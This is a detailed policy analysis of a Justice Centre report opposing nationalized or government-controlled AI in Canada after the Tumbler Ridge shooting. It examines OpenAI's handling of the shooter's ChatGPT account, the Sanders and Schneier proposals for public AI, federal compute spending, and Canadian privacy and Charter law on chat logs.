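# The Justice Centre's report against nationalizing AI in Canada after the Tumbler Ridge shooting

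## The shooting, the banned ChatGPT account and the report

On 5 May 2026 the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a legal charity in Calgary, published *The danger of government-controlled Artificial Intelligence*, a policy report opposing state ownership or heavy state regulation of AI in Canada. Nigel Hannaford (2026) wrote it in response to a debate that began with a mass shooting. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small mining town in northeastern British Columbia. Within two weeks Canadians learned that OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, had banned the shooter's account eight months earlier over chats about gun violence and had not told the police.

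Commentators Nathan E. Sanders and Bruce Schneier then argued in the *Globe and Mail* for a publicly owned Canadian AI. British Columbia's premier wanted a law requiring AI companies to report dangerous users. Hannaford opposes both ideas, as well as Bill C-22, the Lawful Access Act, which the federal government introduced in March 2026 to give police and intelligence agencies more access to digital data.

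Hannaford uses "nationalized" for both nationalization and public AI, and he often groups regulation with them as "government control". Strictly, nationalization means that the state takes ownership of an existing company or industry. Public AI means models that public institutions build, fund and run while private companies carry on as before.

### The attack and the account

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar shot and killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at their home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed five pupils and an education assistant, and then herself. The pupils were 12 and 13 years old, according to the British Columbia division of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's federal police force (*RCMP publicly confirm victims of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). Another 27 people were injured, two of them by gunfire.

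Hannaford's executive summary wrongly calls the Tumbler Ridge attack the deadliest mass shooting in Canada since 1989. A gunman in Nova Scotia killed 22 people in April 2020. The body of the report correctly calls Tumbler Ridge the "deadliest school shooting" since the murder of 14 women at Montreal's École Polytechnique in 1989. The error doesn't affect the report's argument, but it appears in the part most people will read.

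Public information about the ChatGPT account comes partly from OpenAI's statements and partly from journalists citing unnamed sources. The company's fullest statement is a letter of 26 February 2026 from Ann M. O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, to Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister. She wrote that an automated system detected the account in June 2025, and that human reviewers then assessed whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policy and whether to refer the case to law enforcement. They found a violation, and OpenAI shut the account down. The reviewers did not refer the case because they saw no "credible and imminent planning", which was the company's threshold for passing a user's chats to police.

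The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, and that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to act. CP24 (2026), a Toronto news channel, reported that OpenAI confirmed staff had considered a referral. Who made the final decision is in dispute. The province of British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September 2026, alleging that the safety team recommended contacting police and that the company's leadership overruled them. No court has ruled on that allegation. O'Leary's letter doesn't mention any such disagreement.

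The American magazine *Mother Jones* published a more specific account of the chats the same month. It reported that OpenAI banned the account because the user wanted advice about mass-killing scenarios with a "famous real-world mall as the target". The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) relayed the story and noted that the magazine did not disclose its sources. OpenAI did not answer requests for comment. If this detail is right, the reviewers saw something more concrete than "scenarios" suggests, although the target discussed was a mall and not the school she attacked.

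After the ban, the shooter opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning banned users missed. O'Leary wrote that the company found the account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. Hannaford doesn't mention the second account. He writes that a full eight months separated the shooter's use of ChatGPT from the attack, but that is true only of the banned account. O'Leary's letter was nearly ten weeks old when the report came out, and the press had covered it. The omission matters because Hannaford uses the eight-month gap to support his doubt that any rule for AI companies could have prevented the attack.

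OpenAI approached the RCMP on its own initiative after the shooting. Staff Sergeant Kris Clark confirmed the contact in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026), a news story from the weekend after the ban became public. Federal ministers called the company to Ottawa, and within days it announced a looser threshold for alerting police. In April Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote a letter to the town, quoted in Fortune (2026), saying he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted police. "I believe an apology is necessary," he wrote. Hannaford's report came out in early May, after this apology, but still describes the company as having "failed", "as some would have it".

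The chats at issue in the June 2025 decision were still under seal in early December 2026. On 3 December, a federal judge in California hearing the lawsuits of the province and the victims ordered their release for 8 December, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The order excludes the chats about weapons and explosives, for which the parties are to propose a narrower sealing arrangement. OpenAI had fought to keep all of the logs secret, citing British Columbia's privacy law among its reasons. The judge answered that nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest and that the province itself opposed the sealing. Hannaford, like nearly everyone else, therefore knew the conversations only second-hand when he wrote about them.

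### The Justice Centre and Nigel Hannaford

The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms was founded in 2010, and its president is John Carpay. It describes its work as defending Canadians' constitutional rights "through litigation and education", at no charge to the people it represents. Donors fund this work, and the centre takes no government money. It says donations have funded hundreds of cases.

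The cases the Justice Centre highlights suggest its outlook. It supported people on trial for their part in the Freedom Convoy, the 2022 protest in which truckers and others occupied central Ottawa over pandemic rules. It also backed a court challenge to the federal government's use of the Emergencies Act against that protest, brought by a man whose bank account the authorities had frozen. Another client faced a $5,000 ticket for refusing to use ArriveCAN, the app travellers used to submit health information at the border. Hannaford draws on the Emergencies Act case in the AI report. He cites the frozen accounts as proof that a government "is not always a force for good", and his bibliography includes the centre's own article on a federal court upholding a ruling against the government.

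The centre also campaigns, and its home page offers visitors a ready-made letter to their member of Parliament opposing Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. The government introduced the bill, which would place duties on chatbot services, in June 2026. In its press material, the centre calls itself "Canada's leading civil liberties organization". None of this counts against Hannaford's arguments, but it helps explain his choice of examples. An organization that regularly sues governments has many cases of government overreach to draw on, and fewer of harm by private companies.

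The centre describes Hannaford only as a "veteran journalist and public policy analyst". His bibliography lists two Justice Centre reports from the preceding months, both credited to the centre rather than an individual. *Privacy Collapse and the Expanding Surveillance State* is from February 2026, and *Mission Creep*, from March, asks whether Canada should abolish its broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, the CRTC. Hannaford returns to both themes in the report on AI, where he uses the CRTC as his model of what a state does once it has some control over what people see.

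### The argument and the recommendations

Version 1.0 of the report, which the centre says it may update, is 22 pages long. The argument takes up about a dozen of those pages, between an executive summary and a bibliography. Hannaford begins with the shooting and the proposals that followed it, and briefly asks whether they would have worked. The longest part covers what he calls the proposals' constitutional implications: political bias, loss of privacy, and self-censorship. He ends with two pages on Bill C-22 and a conclusion.

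Hannaford argues that people use chatbots to think in private, trying out ideas and asking things they would not ask another person. If the state owned the chatbot, it could watch and steer those exchanges, and users would have to rely on its self-restraint. If the state instead regulated private companies, they would fear the penalty for missing a dangerous user and hand over far too much, including conversations no judge had authorized the police to see. Section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects people against unreasonable search or seizure by the state, and Hannaford holds that the state cannot avoid that limit by having a company do the searching. He also argues that users who suspect someone is watching will censor themselves, and that Bill C-22 would make these problems worse by easing police access to data. He suggests the measures might well have failed in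 Tumbler Ridge anyway, since the police already knew the shooter and had removed guns from the home and then returned them.

These claims depend on one another less than the report's single title implies. A reader could share Hannaford's fear of a state-run chatbot and still favour a reporting duty, which would legally require AI companies to tell police about users who appear dangerous. Another reader could oppose the duty without sharing that fear. Bill C-22 has the weakest connection to the other subjects. Hannaford concedes that nobody has presented it as a way to prevent mass shootings, and it descends from earlier bills on police access that have nothing to do with Tumbler Ridge. His general concern with how easily the state can get at personal data connects it to the rest.

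He ends by recommending that Parliament resist calls to nationalize or "centrally control" AI systems and reject Bill C-22, which includes provisions on retaining data and compelling access. He also recommends that Parliament maintain robust warrant requirements for all state access to personal data and limit that access to "serious, imminent, and credible threats".

Despite the word "maintain", that last recommendation would tighten the law considerably if enacted as written. Police often seek warrants to investigate past crimes, such as fraud, where no threat is imminent. Read literally, Hannaford's limit would have kept the RCMP from demanding Van Rootselaar's chats after the attack, because she was dead and the danger had passed. He can hardly mean this, but the report contains no exception for past crimes.

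The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms' news release for the report, *New report warns against government-controlled Artificial Intelligence in Canada*, expands the list from three items to five. It adds calls for "narrowly tailored safeguards" and for protecting freedom of thought and inquiry. Both have a basis in the report, whose abstract mentions tailored, warrant-based safeguards and whose closing lines mention spaces in which to think freely. Neither addition specifies an action for Parliament to take, so the list of three is the better guide to what Hannaford wants.

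Just before the recommendations, Hannaford makes a concession that the news release leaves out. He writes that AI companies do not have "clean hands". Their systems can infer sensitive facts that users never disclosed, and build profiles that users neither expect nor fully control. This "may justify carefully tailored government regulation". That seems inconsistent with the earlier pages, which present regulation as a milder form of state control. The most natural reading is that he objects to rules that send users' chats to the state, but not to rules that restrict what companies do with the data for their own ends. If so, he would probably accept a privacy law for chatbots but not a reporting duty. Hannaford does not make this distinction himself, and none of his recommendations follows from the concession.

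### Kinds of data and standards of proof

Much of the dispute is about exactly what the police would get and how strong their reasons would have to be, for example if a woman asked a chatbot whether her husband's behaviour amounted to abuse.

- The **content** is her question and the chatbot's reply.
- The **metadata** are the facts about the exchange: that it began at 1:40 a.m., lasted 25 minutes and came from a certain IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection and often gives away a rough location.
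- The **subscriber information** is whatever identifies her as the customer, such as her name, her billing address and the date she opened the account.

Hannaford does not distinguish consistently between subscriber information and metadata. In a footnote he counts names and billing details as metadata, but in his pages on Bill C-22 he mostly treats the two as separate. The distinction is useful to investigators because subscriber information links a name to an account, while metadata show when and from where somebody used it. Hannaford is right that many such records together can reveal a person's habits, though a single one reveals very little. Only content shows what the user was asking about. The content of Van Rootselaar's sessions alarmed OpenAI's staff in June 2025, but their times and lengths would probably have looked like any other teenager's.

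Canadian law has two relevant standards for how strong the reasons must be. "Reasonable grounds to suspect" requires a reasonable possibility of crime, while "reasonable grounds to believe" requires a reasonable probability, which is harder to show. Both require facts that an officer can present to a judge, not just a hunch.

Hannaford objects that Bill C-22 would let police obtain subscriber information and metadata when a crime is reasonably possible. He wants a higher standard, roughly that a crime is probable. For example, a user might ask a chatbot over several evenings what time the caretaker locks up at a named school and which side doors stay open. An officer might well persuade a judge that those questions make a crime reasonably possible, though a novelist could have asked them too. If the same user also wrote that he had bought a rifle and picked a day, a crime would look probable,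 and the officer could meet the higher standard.

OpenAI's old threshold was a company's private rule for volunteering information. Unlike the two legal standards, which measure only likelihood, it also depended on how soon violence might come. Police can have solid grounds to suspect, or even believe, that a user is planning a crime months away, but a reviewer looking for "imminent" planning would not report that user. Hannaford's own limit on state access has the same gap because it also refers to "imminent" threats.

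## What the calls for nationalized AI proposed

"Nationalized AI" can mean four different things. A government could take ownership of a company such as OpenAI, or it could fund public AI. It could also own only the data centres and chips on which other people train and run their models, or control private companies through regulation alone.

The state would gain something different in each case. A takeover would give it an archive of past conversations, while a new public model would start with no users. If the state owned a data centre, it could rent out machines without running a chatbot. As a regulator, it would get whatever its rules required, which might be a yearly safety report or the chats themselves.

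Regulation seems to have had the most support after Tumbler Ridge. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wanted a national threshold for alerting police, according to Fortune. A contributor to The Tyee (2026), a British Columbia news site, argued for binding legislation and saw OpenAI's voluntary concessions as an attempt to avoid real obligations. Hannaford writes that nationalization and regulation "point in the same direction", towards surveillance or control. The Tyee's contributor is a counterexample, because they wanted strict duties for AI companies but denied that "more efficient surveillance of users" was the answer.

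### The March essay

Nathan E. Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, made the case for a public model in *OpenAI Has Shown It Cannot Be Trusted. Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (2026). Both are affiliates of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which summarized the essay on its website. Sanders and Schneier begin by asking whether the $2 billion the federal government was putting into computing power for AI over five years would benefit Canadians or pass through to American technology companies. OpenAI was seeking a share of the money. The company was promoting a programme called "OpenAI for Countries", and its top lobbyist in the region had met Evan Solomon, the AI minister.

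They fault OpenAI as much for its lack of candour as for its decision not to call the police. They write that an OpenAI representative met the British Columbia government after the shooting and said nothing about the account, that the company went to the police only after that meeting, and that the public would never have known without the Wall Street Journal. They also state as fact that employees wanted to alert police and that the company rebuffed them, although who decided what is still in dispute. They give privacy one sentence, allowing that there may be "a discussion to be had".

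They conclude from this that AI directed by corporations will reflect corporate interests. One company's silence is weak evidence for such a general claim. Their second reason is better and doesn't depend on the shooting. They argue that the AI giants are American companies, subject to American law and increasingly deferential to President Trump. OpenAI describes its programme for foreign governments as coordinated with the US government. Building the data centre in Canada would not change who controls the company, so a country that runs its essential services on such a system can lose it through a decision made abroad.

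Sanders and Schneier argue that Canadian AI companies don't solve the problem, because they also work for profit. They write that the "only real alternative" is a public model that Canadian universities and public agencies build and operate.

That step leaves out existing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can copy. A Canadian university or company could run one on machines in Canada, and no American company could then switch it off. The argument from dependence therefore supports running models on hardware in Canada at least as well as it supports training a new Canadian model. A home-built model would add control over training, such as which copyrighted works go in and how much effort goes into reducing bias. Sanders and Schneier want the public to have a say in those choices, but they don't explain why that would require a new model.

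Most of the uses they imagine are tools inside public services, such as software that triages radiology scans, a tutor trained on provincial curriculums, a system that matches job seekers with government programs, and one that improves transit schedules. Few of these involve anyone confiding in a chatbot. But they also want Canadian users and developers to have a public alternative to the corporate platforms, and they approve of free consumer chatbots built on the Swiss model they admire, so it is reasonable for Hannaford to ask what a public chatbot would mean for privacy.

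The essay gives little detail on oversight. It lists questions that democratic bodies should settle, including how to ration access when demand is too high, how to license the model for policing or medicine, and what to do in a case like Tumbler Ridge. It suggests no answer to the last question, and does not say which agency would run the model or how Parliament would supervise it. It ends by asking Ottawa to put its $2 billion towards a fully open public model rather than treat the money as a way to attract private capital.

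The essay contains no plan to seize companies, and the word "nationalized" appears only in its headline. Newspaper editors often write the headlines, but Schneier kept this one when he republished the essay on his own site, so the authors bear some of the blame if readers expected such a plan.

### Apertus, the Swiss model

Sanders and Schneier cite Apertus, a language model released in September 2025, as evidence that a country can do this. ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and with federal money. It has 70 billion parameters, the numerical values set during training. Sanders and Schneier estimate that this is perhaps a hundredth the scale of the largest commercial models. Anyone may use it and build on it for free. They add that its makers used hydropower and trained it without pirated works.

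They give no figure for the cost, saying only that it was "a tiny fraction" of the billions that corporate labs spend each year. That comparison makes Apertus look cheaper than it was, because the labs' annual spending pays for many training runs and for serving hundreds of millions of people. The Swiss also trained their model on scientific computers they already had, while Canada would have to build or rent much of the capacity first. Canada has set aside $2 billion and could probably afford a public model on this scale, but the Swiss cost is a poor guide to what it would pay.

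The authors admit that Apertus performs about a year or two behind the major commercial models, but call this "more than adequate" for the vast majority of applications. They offer no tests in support. The claim is plausible for hospital paperwork or bus timetables, but less plausible for a general chatbot, which people would have to choose over ChatGPT. By August they were writing that the most advanced models lose their value within months, once a newer one appears. A public model two years behind might serve government departments well, but most Canadians might still type their private questions into an American product.

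One organization can also own a model while another runs the service. Data centres in Switzerland, Germany, Australia and Singapore run Apertus, so a question typed in Singapore need not pass through Switzerland. This affects whether a public owner could read anyone's chats. Hannaford never mentions Apertus, although it is the essay's main example.

### Other advocates of public ownership

Hannaford writes in his executive summary that "policy analysts" have called for nationalized AI. He cites one article, by Sanders and Schneier. Few others in Canada seem to have asked for a publicly built model after the shooting.

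In *Why Canada needs its own Artificial Intelligence*, David Charbonneau, a retired electronics instructor who writes a column in Kamloops, British Columbia, starts from the killings in Tumbler Ridge and repeats several examples from Sanders and Schneier's essay almost word for word. He writes that Canada could have chosen a completely public model, but has so much catching up to do that a partnership with private business is the fastest route. The partner he has in mind is Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses and governments. Sanders and Schneier had ruled out such a partnership.

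Others wanted public ownership of the hardware. Legree (2026), in *Senators, experts push for public ownership of digital industries, AI data centres*, reported in October that Senator Andrew Cardozo was leading a campaign to put Canada Post, the state-owned mail service, or another Crown corporation (a government-owned company) in charge of protecting the country's digital sovereignty. A white paper by a group of Canadian scholars, publicized by the University of Ottawa, also recommends a Crown corporation to run a public cloud. Neither idea depends on anything OpenAI did. Wilson and Chernomas (2026), in *Canadian AI*, a July opinion piece in the Winnipeg Free Press, asked who would own the industry. They complained that an "investor frenzy" was driving hundreds of data-centre proposals and that Canada had no plan guided by the public interest.

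Avi Lewis, leader of the left-wing New Democratic Party (NDP), has called for limits on data centres and regulation of AI rather than a public model, although he campaigned for the leadership on a promise of new public corporations. *Public Options to Stop Price Gouging*, published by Avi Lewis for NDP Leader, presents these corporations as an answer to the cost of housing, food and communications. Less than three weeks before the shooting, Thurton (2026) reported in *NDP leadership candidate Avi Lewis goes after AI data centres* that Lewis wanted a moratorium on such centres. In a May statement from the NDP (2026), he opposed "massive corporate AI data centres" and called for oversight and a regulatory framework. In a June statement responding to the government's AI strategy (NDP, 2026), he repeated the call for regulation and favoured small, targeted systems, but did not mention public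 ownership.

The calls described here are one essay and one column for a public model, and two proposals for a Crown corporation that would own or run infrastructure. No one behind them asked Canada to seize an AI company. Others, for instance in the unions, may have made the case with less notice. Hannaford's use of the plural suggests a movement, but his footnotes document two people.

### Hannaford's account of the essay

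Hannaford summarizes parts of the essay fairly. He reports its argument that commercial values conflict with the public good and its concerns about companies in foreign jurisdictions. He also correctly describes the proposal as publicly funded models that public institutions would oversee.

Hannaford then adds his own comparison, writing that AI would be to information technology "what the CBC is to broadcasting". He also lists public broadcasting among the kinds of infrastructure the essay invokes, although the essay's examples are transportation, water and electricity. The difference matters because a broadcaster decides what to say, whereas a water utility delivers the same water to everyone. Hannaford's comparison may well be the better one, since a language model produces words and its makers have to decide how it answers contested questions. But he should have offered it as an objection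 to the essay instead of including it in his summary.

Hannaford's discussion of political influence has a more serious problem. He claims that Sanders and Schneier call for "precisely" the kind of control he fears. In his account, they argue that if private companies can't be trusted to report alarming chats, the state should build a platform that cannot "fall asleep at its post". He gives no source for that phrase. It does not appear in the essay as Schneier republished it, which is the version Hannaford's footnote links to, and it doesn't seem to come from anyone else in the debate. He may have meant the quotation marks only to set off a figure of speech, as he does with "guide" and "influence" nearby, but most readers will think he is quoting Sanders and Schneier because the sentence describes what they want.

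Hannaford's paraphrase would mislead even without the quotation marks, because it turns an open question into a demand. Sanders and Schneier never ask for a model that reports its users. They list how to handle a case like Tumbler Ridge among the questions for democratic oversight, and a legislature could answer it by forbidding disclosure without a warrant. Hannaford could accurately have said that they are open to a public model that alerts police, and that their anger at OpenAI suggests they might like one.

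His criticism is stronger when he quotes the essay's claim that "transparent, accountable agencies" would let democratic processes govern AI, and calls the assumption behind it unsubstantiated. The essay assumes the agencies would have these qualities by including them in the description. Apertus gives the claim some support, since outsiders can examine an open model in ways that they cannot examine ChatGPT. But examining an open model doesn't reveal whether the agency running it keeps logs of conversations, or who may read them.

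### What Ottawa was already doing

Hannaford says the essay by Sanders and Schneier was not "mere wishful thinking", because federal policy already "appears to check all the boxes" for them. He describes the result as a state-owned model or models. But Sanders and Schneier wrote the essay partly to criticize that policy.

The policy is the Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy. "Compute" is the industry's word for the chips and data centres that AI needs. When the government launched the strategy in December 2024, it divided the money in three, as the Government of Canada's *Canada to drive billions in investments to build domestic AI compute capacity* (2024) sets out:

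| Part of the strategy | Up to | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Compute Challenge | $700 million | New or larger commercial data centres |
| Public supercomputing | $1 billion | Machines for researchers, government and industry |
| Access fund | $300 million | Helping small and medium-sized firms pay for computing |

None of the strategy's three parts pays for a state-owned model. Hannaford cites the $700 million, the part furthest from state ownership. The federal industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), invited companies and consortiums to apply for it. ISED's *AI Compute Challenge* describes the money as federal investment in domestic data centres, and its *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* specifies that these centres are commercial. Sanders and Schneier objected to this use of public money to draw in private capital.

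Hannaford's other evidence is the supercomputer that the government invited applications to build in April 2026. In *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity* (2026), the Government of Canada promised that the infrastructure would be "Canadian-owned". Hannaford interprets this as "Canadian-owned, i.e., government-owned", but nothing in the April release supports that reading, and his footnote cites a different release, from September 2025. Canadians commonly describe private firms as "Canadian-owned". Lewis used the phrase in May for Telus, a telecommunications company with private shareholders, while complaining that Telus had moved Canadian data to Google's cloud.

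The rules for applicants also suggest that the government would not own the machine. Under ISED's *Program guide*, only non-profit organizations, universities and colleges, or consortiums led by one of them may apply. The winner would receive up to about $890 million over seven fiscal years to design, build and operate the machine. "Canadian entities" must own the core hardware or control it by contract, and leased equipment may qualify. Canadian institutions must also decide who uses the system and for what. ISED would therefore fund the machine, and a university might own it.

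The government still chooses the recipient, sets the conditions and calls the result a public supercomputer. According to the OECD, the public part of the strategy also includes a smaller secure facility under Shared Services Canada, the federal government's IT agency. Hannaford would have been right to write that Ottawa was paying for public hardware. But researchers from many institutions will share the supercomputer for their own projects, and owning it does not by itself produce a national chatbot. Applications closed on 1 June 2026, and by early December the government did not appear to have announced a winner.

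The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for ministers, refers to $925.6 million over five years for public AI infrastructure in the 2025 budget. The government had already set aside $800 million of that, so the two sums are easy to double-count.

The Government of Canada published *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) on 4 June, a month after Hannaford's report. The strategy came out of the consultation that Hannaford had cited as a sign of Ottawa's ambitions. It commits the government to dozens of actions, but building a state-owned model isn't among them. For home-grown models, the government promises to support Canadian developers and highlights two that are independent of the state, Cohere and LawZero. LawZero is a Montreal non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025 to develop safer AI systems.

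The government repeated its promise of a public supercomputer and left most other hardware to business. It expects Canada's commercial users to need 5.5 gigawatts of AI computing by 2030 and foreign cloud companies to supply much of it. The Canadian-controlled alternative would come from partnerships with private investors, which had proposed 850 megawatts by 2030. Wilson and Chernomas compare that figure with the more than 20 gigawatts that all current data-centre proposals in Canada would draw.

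Three items in the strategy come closer to what Hannaford feared or to what Sanders and Schneier wanted. A new $500 million fund will let the government take equity stakes "at times" in promising Canadian AI firms. This partial state ownership of existing companies goes further than anything in the March essay. The government also promises every post-secondary student access to "trusted AI agents", without saying who will make them, and promises to help sustain open-source AI in the public interest, which is the closest the strategy comes to Apertus. Hannaford could not have known of these plans in May. If the Justice Centre updates the report, the equity stakes would be better evidence for his concern than the supercomputer.

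Spending since then has followed the same pattern. In November the government pledged 500 megawatts of sovereign computing capacity, which *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (Nichols, 2026) presents as help for startups that larger buyers are crowding out. Later that month Solomon announced the next phase of the access fund for smaller firms. *Ottawa's AI compute fund now favours Canadian-owned clouds* (Potter, 2026) reports that a $700 million addition brings the fund to $1 billion. The government will pay 80 percent of a firm's costs if the firm buys from a "sovereign" provider, according to *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs under AI Compute Access* (Nichols, 2026). Ottawa is subsidizing companies to buy computing from suppliers under Canadian control, whereas the white paper recommends, roughly, that the government serve them from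 a state cloud.

### The August essay on OpenAI and Anthropic

Sanders and Schneier later called for nationalization in the strict sense, but for the United States. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026), published in the Guardian on 23 August, proposes that the country take over these two leading AI companies if they fail in the financial markets.

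They think the AI companies are likely to fail. Models are expensive to train and lose their value quickly, the best ones behave much alike, and open-source and Chinese competitors only a few months behind give theirs away. Under the proposal, the government would "catch the companies as they fall" because many people rely on their products. It would split each company in two. National laboratories supervised by Congress would develop the models, and local or regional bodies would run the data centres like water or power utilities. Staff would earn civil-service pay, and executives and investors would get no large payouts.

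The condition had not been met by early December. In November, Anthropic held what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever.

The August essay appeared more than three months after Hannaford's report, so it can't excuse his reading of the March one. It does show that Schneier and Sanders are comfortable with state ownership on a scale that would alarm him, and say so plainly when they mean it. A takeover of OpenAI would also give the US government the accounts and stored conversations of the company's users, including Canadians, unless Congress arranged otherwise. Schneier and Sanders discuss advertising, training data and executive pay, but not who could read those conversations.

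## Would state ownership let the government read and steer chats?

Hannaford makes two separate arguments against a publicly owned chatbot. One is that the government could read what people type:

1. Whoever owns a chatbot has the technical means to see who uses it and what they type.
2. Ownership also gives the right to look.
3. The state would own a public chatbot.
4. Users would therefore have privacy only for as long as the government chose not to look.

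Hannaford calls that restraint "a fragile safeguard". His other argument is that the government could steer the answers:

1. Ottawa has already used its power over broadcasters, online platforms and banks to influence what Canadians see or to punish lawful activity.
2. A government that controls a model can decide how it answers.
3. A state-run model would therefore probably reflect the biases and ambitions of the government controlling it.

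He doesn't number his premises, and he switches between ownership and regulation. His privacy argument depends heavily on the claim that owners have a right to look, which he supports only with analogies. His bias argument depends on three precedents, and in all three the government was giving orders to private companies, not running its own service.

### Who would hold the chat logs

A language model can't answer a question while it is encrypted, so the text has to be readable on the machine that runs the model. Whoever operates that machine can read the chats as they pass through. The operator also chooses whether to keep them, and might store every conversation under the user's name, store it for a month in case of abuse, or delete it when the user closes the window. This access belongs to the operator, who, as with Apertus, may not be the owner.

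| Design | Who holds the chat logs | How the government could get them |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot hosted by a department | The department, or a cloud company working for it | It already has them |
| Chatbot run by a university or arm's-length body | The university or body | By asking, or with a court order |
| Open-weight model on the user's own computer | The user, if anyone | By searching the computer, normally with a warrant |

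Hannaford is right about the technical means if a department hosts the chatbot. Officials could search the logs without asking another organization, unless the system was designed to stop them.

A university or an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but don't direct day to day, could refuse an informal request. How long it could hold out would depend on its budget and its founding law. The broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, is a useful test because it is supposed to be independent of cabinet. In May 2026 it announced that streaming services would have to spend 15 percent on Canadian programming. *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants* (Geist, 2026) recounts that the government quickly promised a policy direction to undo that decision. Global News' *Ottawa orders CRTC review of streamer spending rules, citing consumer cost* reports that the government's reason was the cost to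 consumers.

Cabinet can therefore overrule an arm's-length body, but it must do so in public. Under the Government of Canada's *Broadcasting Act* (1991), the minister must publish a proposed direction, invite comments on it and lay it before both Houses of Parliament. Parliament could require any instruction to the operator of a public chatbot to be made public in the same way. Without such a rule, the operator might comply with a private request from the ministry that funds it.

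The argument about monitoring fails almost completely if people run an open-weight model on their own computers. Even if the government owned the model and had paid for all its training, nothing users typed would leave their computers. But a model with 70 billion parameters, such as Apertus, takes up about 35 gigabytes of memory even when compressed to half a byte per parameter, which is more than most home computers have. A version with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 gigabytes and would fit on an ordinary laptop, but it would give worse answers. Most people would probably use a version hosted by somebody else, who could keep their chats.

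Private companies can also read their users' chats. OpenAI held Jesse Van Rootselaar's, and its staff read them. But a government can do more with what it reads. OpenAI could close an account, whereas a government can prosecute users, audit their taxes or refuse them a visa. Hannaford's concern would be stronger if he had based it on these powers, because a department that hosts a chatbot and a police force that wants its logs ultimately answer to the same cabinet.

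### Employers and libraries

Hannaford argues that people using a state-owned model would understand that the state had a right to monitor them. He compares the state to employers, who he says have the right to monitor everything that happens on company hardware, and to public libraries, which he says often keep records of every item a person borrows.

The comparison with employers works better for private companies than for the state. In *R. v. Cole* (2012), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a teacher could reasonably expect some privacy in his personal files on a laptop owned by his school board, although less than on his own machine. The police needed a warrant even though the board had handed the laptop over, but the Court still let prosecutors use the evidence. In 2024 the Court held that the Charter binds Ontario's public school boards, and sided with two teachers whose principal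 had read and photographed a private log left open on a school laptop. A public employer's right to read employees' files is narrower than Hannaford suggests, and a public chatbot's users would not even be employees.

He is right that a library has a record of what each borrower has out today. But many library systems erase the link between borrower and title once the item comes back, unless the borrower owes money on it or has chosen to keep a reading history. The Canadian Federation of Library Associations commits libraries to protecting their users' identities and activities except when a court requires disclosure. Libraries are thus public institutions that could build lasting profiles of people's interests but mostly choose not to.

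A public chatbot could copy that practice by deleting each conversation when it ends. But its operator would have more reason than a library to keep records. Stored chats help engineers find mistakes and let a chatbot remember what a returning user said before. After Tumbler Ridge, the operator would also have reason to keep them so that it could check a user's earlier chats when judging whether a new one is alarming. A government under pressure to prevent the next attack might find deleting chats hard to defend, so Hannaford's distrust of voluntary restraint seems justified here.

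### The Charter and the Privacy Act

Under section 32, the Charter applies to the federal and provincial legislatures and governments, but generally not to private companies. When OpenAI's reviewers read Van Rootselaar's chats on the company's own initiative, they were not carrying out a search that section 8 restricts. A federal official who opened the same chats on a government server would be acting for the state, and section 8 would apply as soon as the official looked if the courts treat such conversations as private.

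Hannaford presents public ownership as undermining the Charter, but doesn't mention that it would also extend the Charter to a kind of monitoring that private companies now carry out without being bound by it. The state would therefore not have an owner's ordinary freedom to look through its own property, though that doesn't make a department's chatbot safe.

It is less clear whether the Charter would apply to a chatbot run by a university. In *McKinney v. University of Guelph* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Charter did not govern Ontario universities' retirement policies, because the universities ran their own affairs. But in 2020 Alberta's Court of Appeal applied the Charter to a university's decision about student expression on campus. In *Eldridge v. British Columbia* (1997), the Supreme Court held that hospitals must respect the Charter when they deliver a specific government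 program. That reasoning would probably cover a university that ran a national chatbot under contract to Ottawa, but it might not cover one that built a model for its own research and let the public try it.

The federal Privacy Act supports Hannaford's argument better than his analogies do. It generally bars federal institutions from disclosing personal information without the person's consent, but the exceptions are broad. Designated investigative bodies, including the RCMP, can ask in writing for information they need to enforce a law or carry out a lawful investigation, and the institution may provide it without a court order. The head of an institution may also disclose information if they believe the public interest clearly outweighs the invasion of privacy. A department could therefore pass a worrying chat to the police even without a duty to report it.

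These exceptions allow disclosure but don't require it, and they don't override the Charter. If the police obtained somebody's intimate conversations with only a letter, a judge could find a breach of section 8 and exclude the evidence. That remedy mainly helps people who end up in court. Someone whose chats an investigator reads and then sets aside may never find out. Hannaford's bibliography lists the federal privacy law for companies but not the one containing these exceptions, although it would govern the department he is worried about.

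He would probably reply that a government can change the rules that bind it. Parliament can amend the Privacy Act by an ordinary vote. Canadian privacy law is already in flux, and the government introduced a long-awaited privacy bill in June, according to *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (Karadeglija, 2026). The Charter is harder to change, but section 33 lets Parliament or a provincial legislature override some of its rights, including those in section 8, for renewable five-year periods.

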